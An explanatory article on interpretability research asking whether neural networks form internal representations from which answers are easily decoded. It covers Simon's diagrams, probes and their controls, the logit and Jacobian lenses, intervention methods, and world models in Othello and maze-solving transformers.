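# Do AI systems form internal representations from which answers can be easily decoded?

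## What makes an answer easy to read from a representation

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. Today's language models and image models are built on neural networks. While a network processes an input, it computes long internal lists of numbers, which researchers study to learn what information they hold and in what form. The form matters because the same facts can make a question easy or hard to answer, depending on how they are arranged. For example, multiplying 27 by 14 is much easier in Arabic numerals than in Roman numerals, although both notations name the same numbers. Researchers have not settled whether training leads networks to arrange a problem so that its answer takes almost no further work to find.

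Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, thought that all problem solving might work this way. In *The Psychology of Thinking* and *The Science of Design*, two chapters of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, he wrote that "solving a problem simply means representing it so as to make the solution transparent". He argued from mathematics, where the premises already imply the conclusion and a proof only makes it easier to see.

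### Number scrabble

Simon's example was a game he called number scrabble. Nine cards, numbered 1 to 9, lie face up between two players, who take turns drawing one. The first player to hold three cards that add up to 15 wins. If the cards run out first, the game is a draw.

Players have to do arithmetic constantly when the game is in this form. Of the 84 ways to pick three cards from nine, eight add up to 15, and each player has to keep track of which of those eight are still open. Suppose Alice takes 5, Bob takes 9 and Alice takes 4. Alice now needs only a 6, so Bob takes it. Alice then takes 3. Bob has now lost, because Alice can finish with 8 (3 + 4 + 8) or 7 (3 + 5 + 7) and Bob can take only one of them, but this takes a moment to work out.

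Now put the same nine numbers in a magic square:

| 4 | 9 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 1 | 6 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three different numbers from 1 to 9 do, so number scrabble is the same game as noughts and crosses. Alice took the centre, Bob took the top middle, and Alice took the top left corner. Bob blocked the diagonal by taking the bottom right corner. Alice then took the middle left, threatening to complete both the left column and the middle row. Anyone who knows noughts and crosses can see this double threat without adding anything up.

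The trick works only because the lines of the square match the winning triples exactly. *The Classification of Magic SET Squares* (2020), a paper about the card game SET, describes a variant of noughts and crosses in which diagonals that wrap around the edge of the square also count as lines. This variant is not equivalent to the game about 15. It cannot end in a draw, because the first player would hold five cards once the square was full, and any five cards of such a square include a winning triple.

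People use different strategies when the form of a game changes. Zhang (1993), in *The Interaction between Perceptual and Cognitive Processes*, found this in experiments with noughts and crosses and several isomorphs, games with the same structure in a different form. The strategies affected how people played much more than planning did.

Simon allowed that his general claim might be "too exaggerated a view", and number scrabble gives a reason for caution, because somebody first has to come up with the magic square. The change of representation moves the hard work earlier, so that a player does it once and reuses the result in every later game. It also helps only a player who already knows how to play noughts and crosses.

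### The same information at a different cost

Larkin and Simon (1987) made this idea more precise in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*. They call two representations informationally equivalent if everything in each can be inferred from the other. Two informationally equivalent representations are also computationally equivalent if every inference that is quick and easy from one is quick and easy from the other. The row of cards and the magic square are informationally equivalent, since either can be rebuilt from the other, but they are far from computationally equivalent.

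*Informational equivalence but computational differences?* (Waszek, 2023) illustrates the difference in search time with a university that keeps its student files on shelves in order of student number. Given a number, an archivist finds the file about equally fast whether the university has three students or thousands. Given only a name, the archivist may have to go through every file, which takes time proportional to the number of students. Shelving the same files alphabetically keeps all the information but makes the search by name quick and the search by number slow.

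Larkin and Simon applied the idea to a school physics problem in which two weights hang from an arrangement of ropes and three pulleys, and the task is to find the ratio of the weights that makes the system balance. They first wrote the problem as a list of formal sentences ("this weight hangs from that rope"). Seven inferences show that one weight must be five times as heavy as the other. None is difficult, but each needs facts from different places in the list, and the first and last also require checking every entry to confirm that no other rope supports the weight in question. Using a simple rule for how attention moves along the list, Larkin and Simon counted 138 checks.

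Larkin and Simon then indexed the same facts by location, as a drawing does. All the facts about one spot became available together, and attention could then move to one of at most two adjacent spots. The solution took the same seven inferences but almost no searching. It also needed no labels, because a drawing shows which pulley a rope runs over. The figure of 138 checks comes from a model of a reader, not from timing people, and a reader who searched the list more cleverly would need fewer. Larkin and Simon also assumed that shifting attention to a neighbouring location takes little effort. But the advantage of grouping facts by location does not depend on the exact number of checks.

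In a geometry proof, the diagram saved a different kind of work: making explicit what the problem statement only implied. The problem describes two lines that cross between a pair of parallel lines, and asks for a proof that the two triangles they form are congruent. The statement never lists the corners, sides and angles that the theorems refer to. When Larkin and Simon ran the problem on a computer, the statement supplied 15 elements. Rules that stood in for perception had to add 78 more before the rules of geometry could finish the proof with another 10. A person who draws the figure gets most of those 78 by looking at it, and Larkin and Simon assumed this takes essentially no effort.

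But Larkin and Simon stress that a diagram helps only a reader who has the right processes for using it. They say this is why physics students so often refuse to draw one, since a student who cannot make physical inferences from a sketch gains nothing by drawing it. Waszek goes further and argues that Larkin and Simon's method never compares two representations on their own, only each representation together with a particular way of using it. The same objection applies to neural networks, where calling an answer easy to read from an internal state means little unless we specify what is reading it.

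### How a neural network holds information

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, and typically applies a simple fixed function to the sums, such as replacing negative values with zero. The result goes to the next layer. An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer and position while it processes an input. A representation is a pattern in the activations that varies systematically with some property of the task, such as which player holds the 5.

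The weights in those sums come from training. For each of a very large number of examples, the network makes a prediction, and a training program measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. This kind of training scores only the prediction and does not directly constrain the activations in between, so if a network arranges a problem in a way that makes the answer easy to read, it does so because the arrangement helped it predict.

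Most current language models are transformers, which keep a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) called the residual stream at each token position. Each layer reads this vector and adds its result to it, and attention heads within the layers carry information from one position to another. Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, what an early layer computes can stay available to much later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, uses the scores to pick a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Many models that handle images cut a picture into small patches and turn each patch into a vector, which they process much like a token.

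The natural way to read an answer from an activation is with a linear readout, which multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. The next layer of the network also begins with weighted sums, so the network itself can recover in a single step whatever a linear readout can.

### Four questions about an internal representation

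Claims that a network "represents" something often run together four questions that need separate evidence.

- Is the information present? It is if some procedure, however elaborate, could recover it from the activations.
- Is it readily decodable? It is if a linear readout, or one of similar simplicity, recovers it clearly better than from suitable control data.
- Does the network use it? It does if changing the information inside the network changes the output as that information predicts.
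- Is it laid out like a diagram or picture? It is if the arrangement of the activations preserves relations in the problem, such as which squares of a board are neighbours.

Researchers look for decodable information with probes, which are small models trained on a frozen network's activations. They test whether the network uses that information by changing the activations directly.

An imaginary network for number scrabble shows how the four differ. Its input is nine numbers, one per card, each 1 if the player holds that card and 0 if not, and it must report whether the player has won. The input already contains the answer, since a player wins by holding three cards that add up to 15. But no linear readout of the input can recover it. Take two winning hands, 4-9-2 and 8-1-6, and two losing hands, 4-9-6 and 8-1-2. Both pairs use the same six cards. Whatever weight a readout gives each card,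 the two winning hands have the same total score as the two losing hands, so no threshold can have both winners above it and both losers below it.

Now suppose the network has a layer that computes eight new numbers, one for each row, column and diagonal of the magic square. For each line, the layer adds up the three inputs, subtracts 2 and replaces a negative result with 0. The result is 1 if the player holds the whole line and 0 otherwise. The total of the eight numbers is above zero exactly when the player has won, so a linear readout now gets the answer right every time. The layer adds no information about the cards, but it does the computation that a reader of the input would otherwise have to do.

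Whether the network uses these eight numbers depends on the later layers. If the output layer adds them up, changing the number for the top row from 0 to 1 will make the network report a win that has not happened. But the later layers might give the eight numbers no weight and compute the answer from other numbers produced alongside them. Changing the top-row number would then have no effect on the output, even though a probe trained on the eight numbers could still decode the answer perfectly.

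The eight numbers are a plain list, not a picture of the square. Nothing in their arrangement puts the 4 next to the 9, and the network would work just as well if it kept them in a different order, with the later weights reordered to match. Still, each number does what Larkin and Simon say a diagram does, because it brings together three facts that are scattered across the input and that a single inference needs.

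### Why a picture is not required

Diagrams on paper often represent things that aren't spatial. In the economist's graph of supply and demand, height stands for price. One line shows how much sellers will offer at each price, another shows how much buyers will take, and the point where they cross gives the market price. If the government taxes each unit sold, the supply line moves up by the amount of the tax, and the new crossing point shows at a glance that the price rises by less than the tax and that sales fall. Simon (1996) points out in the third edition of *The Sciences of the Artificial* that solving two equations gives the same price and quantity by a completely different route. The graph is useful because it puts the facts relevant to the conclusion at one point.

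A representation can give quick access to an answer even when its physical arrangement doesn't suit the question. In Waszek's university example, the archivists could leave the shelves in numerical order and write an alphabetical index instead of moving thousands of files. Staff upstairs who asked for a file by name would get it quickly and could not tell which system the basement used. Waszek concludes that Simon's account ultimately defines a representation by the operations that are fast on it, whatever its physical layout. Quick access to an answer in a neural network is therefore no evidence that the network contains a map or an image. To show a diagram-like layout, researchers have to examine how the activations are arranged.

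Human memory gives similar grounds for caution, although psychologists have long disputed whether mental images are pictorial at all. Simon describes an experiment in which people memorise the magic square and then answer questions about it without looking. He expected them to name the number to the right of 3 much faster than the number diagonally above and to the right of it. The two would be about equally easy if people stored the square as a photograph, but the first would be easier if they stored it as three rows, each a short list. Simon gives no timings, but he also cites chess experiments by Adriaan de Groot that do have results. De Groot showed players a position from a real game for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. Masters placed 20 or more pieces almost without error, while weak players got hardly any right. When the same number of pieces were scattered at random,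 the masters did only marginally better than weak players had done with real positions. A special gift for visual imagery would have helped the masters with both kinds of board, so Simon inferred that they remembered relations among the pieces, such as which pawn was under attack and which knight defended it.

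## How researchers read a network's internal state and test whether it is used

Researchers can record every activation in a neural network and change any value in it while it runs. De Groot had less access to his subjects, since he could only infer chess masters' memories from the pieces they put back on the board.

### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations indicate whether each word is a noun, a verb or some other part of speech. She runs the model on sentences that linguists have labelled and stores each word's activation at one layer. She then trains a linear probe, which computes a separate weighted sum of the activation's values for each possible label and picks the label with the highest total. Training adjusts the weights to make the probe as accurate as possible on most of the sentences, and she then measures its accuracy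 on the rest.

When a probe predicts labels, researchers report its accuracy. When it predicts a quantity such as a distance or a date, they usually report R², which compares the probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the average. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than that guess. Accuracy needs a similar comparison because if nine words in ten were nouns, a probe that always answered "noun" would be 90% accurate without using the network's internal state.

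Exclusive-or is the smallest problem that a linear probe cannot solve. It takes two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

| x | y | Exclusive-or | xy | x + y − 2xy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A linear probe given only x and y gets at most three of the four cases right. For example, it can answer 1 whenever x + y is above one half, which is wrong only when both inputs are 1. It cannot get all four right because, whatever the weights, the two cases with answer 1 have the same total score as the two with answer 0. This is also why no linear readout could find the winning hands in number scrabble.

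If the product xy is included as a third number, the weighted sum x + y − 2xy equals the answer in every case, so a linear probe is always right. The product adds no information beyond x and y, but it lets the probe get the answer without multiplying them.

### When the probe solves the problem itself

A nonlinear probe can also do this multiplication itself. Researchers often use such probes, which are small neural networks with one or two hidden layers between the activation and the answer. Two hidden units are enough to compute exclusive-or. One computes x + y and the other x + y − 1, with negative results replaced by 0. Subtracting twice the second from the first gives the right answer in all four cases, so a nonlinear probe can score 100% on the raw inputs, before any network has processed them.

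Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation loses no information about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. They therefore also test the probe on a control task, whose answers the representation cannot already encode. In their experiments, the real task was to label words in English sentences with one of 45 parts of speech, using the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random label and used that label wherever the word occurred. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

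| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 21 points on the random one, so its high accuracy on parts of speech shows little about ELMo. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that probes exploit this.

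*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internals, still gives selectivity as the standard answer to this worry. But selectivity assumes that accuracy on a random task depends only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where this seems wrong. Its method, which queries a language model through a prompt instead of attaching a separate classifier, reached about 74% accuracy on random word labels. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made it the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Even when the labels are random, a probe has to identify each word from the activations, so accuracy on the random task partly measures how clearly the activations encode word identity.

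A control also has to test for the particular shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before its final answer) would correct the answer when copied into a run where the model answered directly. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gave all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the paper's main layers beat the shuffled control, so they were detecting more than position.

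### Measuring the effort a readout takes

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to achieve a probe's accuracy. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, a label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so confident correct predictions require few bits. But Bob does not start with the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to send it to him.

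One of their methods, online coding, accounts for the probe's complexity without sending any weights. Alice sends Bob the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. They each train an identical probe on these labels, and Alice uses hers to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. If the labels follow a simple rule in the activations, the probe learns it early and Alice needs few bits to send the rest. She needs many bits per label for much longer if the probe has to memorise the labels one by one.

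Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison with a large nonlinear probe. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for real parts of speech and 91.9% for random labels, but the real labels took 96 kilobits to send and the random ones took 515. On the layer below, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real ones still took fewer bits (173 kilobits against 302). A second method, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave similar results. The results changed little across ten probe settings, whereas accuracy comparisons depended heavily on the choice of probe.

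Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the reader part of the definition of information. Their example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In standard information theory, the messages carry a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, even if nobody can decrypt them. Xu and colleagues first fix a family V of predictors that the reader can use, such as all linear probes. The usable information that X provides about Y is then

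I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y) is the average number of bits the best predictor in V needs for each value of Y without access to X, and H_V(Y | X) is the average number with access to X. If V contains every possible function, the difference between the two is the mutual information. With suitable restrictions on V, the difference becomes R².

Exclusive-or shows the difference. If the four cases are equally likely, a reader who sees neither input needs 1 bit for the answer. A linear probe that sees x and y, and has to give probabilities, still needs 1 bit on average, because whatever it gains by being confident on three cases it loses on the fourth. Its usable information is therefore 0 bits. Once the product xy is also available, the probe can predict the answer with arbitrarily high confidence, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. Mutual information is 1 bit in both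 cases, since x and y already determine the answer. Processing data can never increase mutual information, but it can increase usable information, as decrypting a message does (*Mecha-nudges for Machines*, 2026). Usable information thus gives a numerical form to Larkin and Simon's distinction between the information in a representation and the effort needed to use it. Its value depends on the chosen reader, as it must to meet Waszek's objection.

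Whichever score researchers use, they need to compare it with what the probe achieves without the trained network. They can run the same probe on the raw input to see whether the network has made anything easier to read, and on an untrained network of the same shape to see whether training was responsible. Probes on untrained networks can do surprisingly well because random weights still pass on much of the input. A wide layer of random sums, with negative values set to 0, can also make exclusive-or linearly readable by chance. Voita and Titov note that probes are often not much more accurate on trained networks than on untrained ones. *Conditional probing* (2021) includes a baseline in the measure by counting only the usable information that an activation provides beyond that baseline.

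Good controls can make a result clear. *Refit the Probe* (2026) includes tests on parity, which extends exclusive-or to long sequences: the answer is whether the number of 1s is odd. Linear probes on the networks' activations were at least 99.97% accurate. Probes trained the same way on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 percentage points of chance (50%).

### Reading activations with the model's own vocabulary

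A probe can only answer a question that somebody has thought of and collected labels for. Language models offer another way in, because they already contain a readout. The last step of a model multiplies the final residual stream vector by a matrix, W, that gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to an earlier activation h, as if the remaining layers had nothing to add:

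logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

The function norm rescales the vector as the model does before its last step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the website of the AI company Hugging Face, applies the logit lens to Gemma 3, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the lens gives mostly filler such as "been" and "not" at lower layers. "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. Earlier layers might well hold the idea of a spider in a form that the final readout does not fit, because they need not use the same coordinates as the last layer.

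In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic) introduced a correction for this called the Jacobian lens. If we nudge one number in an activation at layer ℓ and run the rest of the model, every number in the final residual stream shifts slightly, both at the same token position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of all these shifts per unit of nudge, with a row for each number in the final vector and a column for each number in the activation.

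The Jacobian for a single prompt reflects whatever that prompt happens to do with the information. To find out what an activation generally disposes the model to say, Gurnee and colleagues average over a thousand prompts, over starting positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The averaged table then stands in for all the layers after ℓ:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

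The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation, on average, makes the model more likely to say now or later. If J_ℓ copied its input, the formula would reduce to the logit lens. In the Gemma example, the Jacobian lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layer 22 to layer 24, several layers before the idea appears in the logit lens. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), fitting the lens takes one backward pass through the model for each number in the final vector, on every prompt. The lens has to be fitted only once per model, and each later reading takes little more computation than one matrix multiplication.

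Because the Jacobian lens uses no labels, it cannot memorise the answers a researcher is looking for. An older method, the tuned lens, is weaker in this respect because it fits a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output, and the map can do some of the predicting. Gurnee and colleagues found that on questions with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to show the final answer from early layers onwards and hide the intermediate step. On six sets of prompts whose intermediate words they knew in advance, the Jacobian lens recovered those words more reliably than either alternative, although it was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. Fixing the target words beforehand matters because a lens produces a ranked list at every layer and position, and someone who already expects "spider" is likely to find a convincing list somewhere.

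The lens can show only concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. For instance, it shows "blackmail" as the fragment "black", and Gurnee and colleagues had to build a separate method to recover the whole word. The lens also does not show how concepts relate to each other. If it lists "spider", "legs" and "eight", a reader cannot tell from the list alone whether "eight" refers to the number of legs or the number of spiders.

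In roughly the first third of a model, the readings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read it. The lens is probably at least part of the cause, because a Jacobian describes the effect of very small changes, and the effect of a whole activation may not be linear. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) show in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that the averaged Jacobian would be the best possible linear approximation of the later layers if activations followed a normal distribution. In Qwen3-8B, an open language model, they found that the errors from curvature and from departures from that distribution were both larger in layers further from the output.

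In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object that transformer activations are known to be far from normally distributed, and that an average of many Jacobians may not behave like any one of them. They analyse which directions survive the averaging (a direction is a fixed pattern of change across the numbers in an activation). The lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer, stay steady across later positions and are similar in every context. An important direction can cancel out almost entirely if it has opposite effects in different contexts. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) reports that a variant called the R-lens, which uses different rules to calculate the effects of a small change to an activation, can also make different directions stand out, especially in early layers. The model may therefore still hold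 a concept, and even use it, when the word for it is missing from a reading.

### Changing an activation to see what happens

Researchers test whether a network uses the information a probe or lens recovers by changing that information inside the network and observing the output. The methods are easy to compare on a hypothetical exclusive-or network. Its hidden layer holds x, y and xy, and it outputs 1 if x + y − 2xy is above one half.

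Ablation removes part of the internal state. If a researcher sets xy to 0, the network wrongly answers 1 when x and y are both 1, but still answers correctly for the other three inputs. Someone who tested only those three would wrongly conclude that the product doesn't matter. In a language model, information usually lies along a direction rather than in a single number, so researchers subtract the part of the activation that lies along that direction.

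If ablation changes nothing, the network may have a spare copy of the information. Suppose the network held xy twice and the output layer used whichever copy was larger. Removing either copy alone would have no effect, even though the network needs at least one. *Refit the Probe* argues in its subtitle that ablating a single direction "is not a necessity test" for this kind of reason. As the title suggests, researchers can train a new probe after the ablation to check whether the information is still there. An ablation that breaks the network can also mislead, because it may push the activation into a state that never occurs in normal use, causing later layers to fail for reasons unrelated to the information removed. Researchers can guard against this by removing something irrelevant of similar size and checking that the network still works.

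Patching replaces part of the internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input. Suppose the researcher runs the network on x = 1, y = 1, records that xy is 1, and copies this value into a run on x = 1, y = 0. The output layer now computes 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 and answers 0, as it would if both inputs were 1. This is stronger evidence than a breakdown, because the researcher could predict the new answer. But a patch copies everything in the part it replaces. Copying the entire hidden layer would also produce the answer 0, whatever the layer represented, because it would reproduce the rest of the other run. Patching is therefore most informative when the patch is small and the two inputs differ in only one respect.

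The Jacobian lens allows a more selective exchange. It gives each token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues measure how strongly an activation points along the directions for two words, then swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. When they swapped the amounts for "spider" and "ant" while Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model, was processing a question about the number of legs, the model answered 6 instead of 8.

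Steering adds a chosen amount of some direction to an activation, or sets the activation to a chosen value. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose value tracked whether a review was positive or negative. The network wrote positive text when they fixed that unit at 1 and negative text when they fixed it at −1.

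Successful steering shows that later layers respond to a direction, but not that the direction represents what the researcher thinks it does. In the exclusive-or network, adding 1 to xy makes the output 0 for every input, but only because the output layer subtracts xy. The value xy doesn't represent "the answer is 0", since when x and y are both 0, the answer is 0 but xy is 0 too. A large push has the same problem as ablation, since it can produce activations that the network would never reach by itself.

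All three methods are harder to apply to a transformer, because several layers may read the same information from the residual stream and write it back. An edit at one layer may fail because a later layer restores the original value. An effective intervention may therefore have to change several layers at once, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) note in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*.

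### When a network has learned a world model

Researchers often use the term "world model" loosely for an internal picture of whatever produced the data. Li and colleagues define it using both probing and intervention. Their definition concerns the inside of the network because good performance does not establish that a system has a world model. A program could predict every position in a game of noughts and crosses by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and few people would say that it had a model of the game.

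Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is the living room, and the input X is what the robot's camera sees. The network turns X into activations Z, then turns Z into the output Y, the motor commands. A possible world model M is the robot's position on a floor plan. An observer can find M by looking at the room and marking the position on the plan, or by letting the camera and the first part of the network run and then reading the position from the activations. Z contains the world model if both methods give the same result.

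Both steps that lead to M have to be simple. If the readout from Z could be any function, it could itself compute the position from the camera image, as an overly powerful probe does, so researchers choose a restricted family of readouts beforehand, typically linear ones. The step from the world to M also has to be simple, but simplicity is defined less exactly here. For most real situations, Li and colleagues can only ask that it be a description a person can understand.

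Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases that would still pass. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple readout recovers it from the raw input. This excludes more than it seems to, because in many deterministic systems a long enough run of measurements of a single quantity already contains a distorted copy of the system's full state. If the state consists of n numbers, 2n + 1 consecutive measurements are generally enough, by a theorem of the mathematician Floris Takens. A network trained to predict the next measurement could therefore hold a copy of the state just by retaining its inputs. Similarly, simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of some geography that a linear readout can recover. When the input and the activations differ greatly in size, linear readouts of them are hard to compare, so Li and colleagues suggest using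 a random network as the control.

They call a world model "emergent" if no simple function recovers it from the output either. (Elsewhere in AI research, the word often means that an ability appears suddenly during training.) If a network's task is to report the sentiment of a text, finding sentiment in its activations is unsurprising. The exclusive-or network's answer is learned, because no linear readout gets it from x and y, but not emergent, because producing it is the network's task.

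Finally, a world model is "causal" if some varying aspect of the output depends on the activations only through M. Anyone who knows M can then predict that aspect without knowing anything else about Z. The unit in the Amazon review network meets this condition for the sentiment of the text, though not for the exact characters. Li and colleagues call M "causally complete" if it determines the entire output, and they expect to find such models only in networks trained on small artificial tasks. They recommend testing the causal condition on activations that no real input produces, because two things that always occur together in ordinary data may stop doing so when a researcher edits one of them.

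Real networks meet these conditions only approximately. A readout that beats chance but makes many mistakes may mean the network combines a partial world model with rules of thumb. The definition also doesn't specify how the world model is laid out, so a network can meet every condition without containing anything arranged like a map or picture.

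## Boards, mazes and circles in networks trained on one task

Small networks trained on a single game or puzzle are a good place to look for readable representations. A short program can compute the true state of a board after any sequence of moves, so researchers can compare it with what a probe recovers. They also control all of the training data.

### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves such as "E3, D3, C5" shows where discs were placed but not their current colours.

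Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT only on lists of Othello moves. Each of its 60 tokens stood for a playable square, and nothing in the input indicated which squares were adjacent. After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games cannot explain this, because another copy, trained on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves, was still wrong just 0.02% of the time.

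Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer, while probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that this did not impress her at first, because the activations might hold only a compressed list of the moves, from which a nonlinear probe could compute the board. A control that Li and colleagues ran partly answers this objection. The same nonlinear probes were wrong on more than 25% of squares when trained on an untrained network's activations, so training the network had made the board much easier to recover, though still not with a linear probe.

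The linear probes had failed because of their labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the current player's point of view, instead of black or white. The best linear probe's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%, slightly above the nonlinear probe's 98.7%. Black's discs are "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, so finding a disc's colour again requires an exclusive-or, here of whose turn it is and who owns the disc, which no linear probe can compute. The network doesn't need colours, because whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's. Mitchell, who had tried with collaborators to disprove this result and failed, changed her mind about the probes.

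Both groups also edited the network's internal representation of the board. Changing a white disc to black makes some moves legal and others illegal, so researchers can work out the full set of legal moves after an edit. Li and colleagues changed the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe decoded the new board, then counted the network's wrong or missing moves for that board. The average fell from 2.68 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach, which the network had never seen. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single direction per square to the residual stream, with 0.10 errors for changing a disc's owner and 0.02 for removing a disc.

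The board in Othello-GPT is therefore easy to decode, and the network uses it. It also comes close to meeting Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model, because the discs' owners can't be read linearly from the moves and the network's task never requires it to report them. But the network also has another way to find moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues could sometimes decode the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where they could decode the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. When few empty squares remain, most of them are legal moves, so a cruder rule may be enough. Edits to the board still worked in late positions, with 0.112 errors on average, which suggests that the network uses both methods in parallel.

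Li and colleagues also found some evidence of a board-like layout. When they plotted the weight vectors of their probes and connected those for adjacent squares, the result looked roughly like the board's grid. An untrained network gave a jumbled version of the same grid, so part of the pattern probably comes from the games themselves.

Later work extended the finding to other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) showed that the board could be read linearly even from a network with one layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reported that seven language models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, learned very similar features of the board when trained to predict Othello moves.

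*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that linear probes on layer 5 of Othello-GPT could separate legal from illegal moves. The probes could also tell apart moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap nothing and moves that would be legal only for the other player. Whether a move is legal is the answer the network was trained to predict, so decoding it is less surprising than decoding the board. Cao and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether changing the directions these probes found changes the network's moves.

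### Mazes

A network can also represent the state of a maze, but it needs that state to plan a route, not just to follow a rule. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) wrote each maze as a list of tokens. The list gave every pair of adjacent squares joined by an open passage, in random order, followed by the start, the target and the shortest path.

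Two transformers were trained on different kinds of mazes. The larger one, with 12 layers and about 9.6 million weights, trained on mazes with many forks. The smaller one, with 6 layers and about 1.2 million weights, trained only on corridors without forks. On new six-by-six mazes with forks, the larger network output the exact shortest path 82.4% of the time and the smaller one 24.2%. Both sometimes output paths that went through walls. The smaller one did so on most of these mazes, although its paths nearly always ended at the target.

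Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained one linear probe for each possible wall and applied them all to a single activation, at the marker just before the path begins. In the larger network, the probes were more than 90% accurate at the second layer, so nearly the whole maze could be decoded from one vector before the network produced the first step. This accuracy is slightly inflated because the outer walls are always present, so a probe for one of them can be right by always outputting "wall". In the smaller network, the researchers found no clear linear representation, perhaps because following a corridor doesn't require a map of the maze.

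In the larger network, the walls became easier to decode during the same periods of training when performance on new mazes rose fastest. This fits the idea that a decodable representation of the maze helps the network solve it, but some other change in the network could have caused both. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call the evidence suggestive but incomplete. They did not edit the network's representation of walls, whereas the Othello researchers had edited representations of discs. Among the many other networks they trained, some performed well without a decodable maze, although the very best had one.

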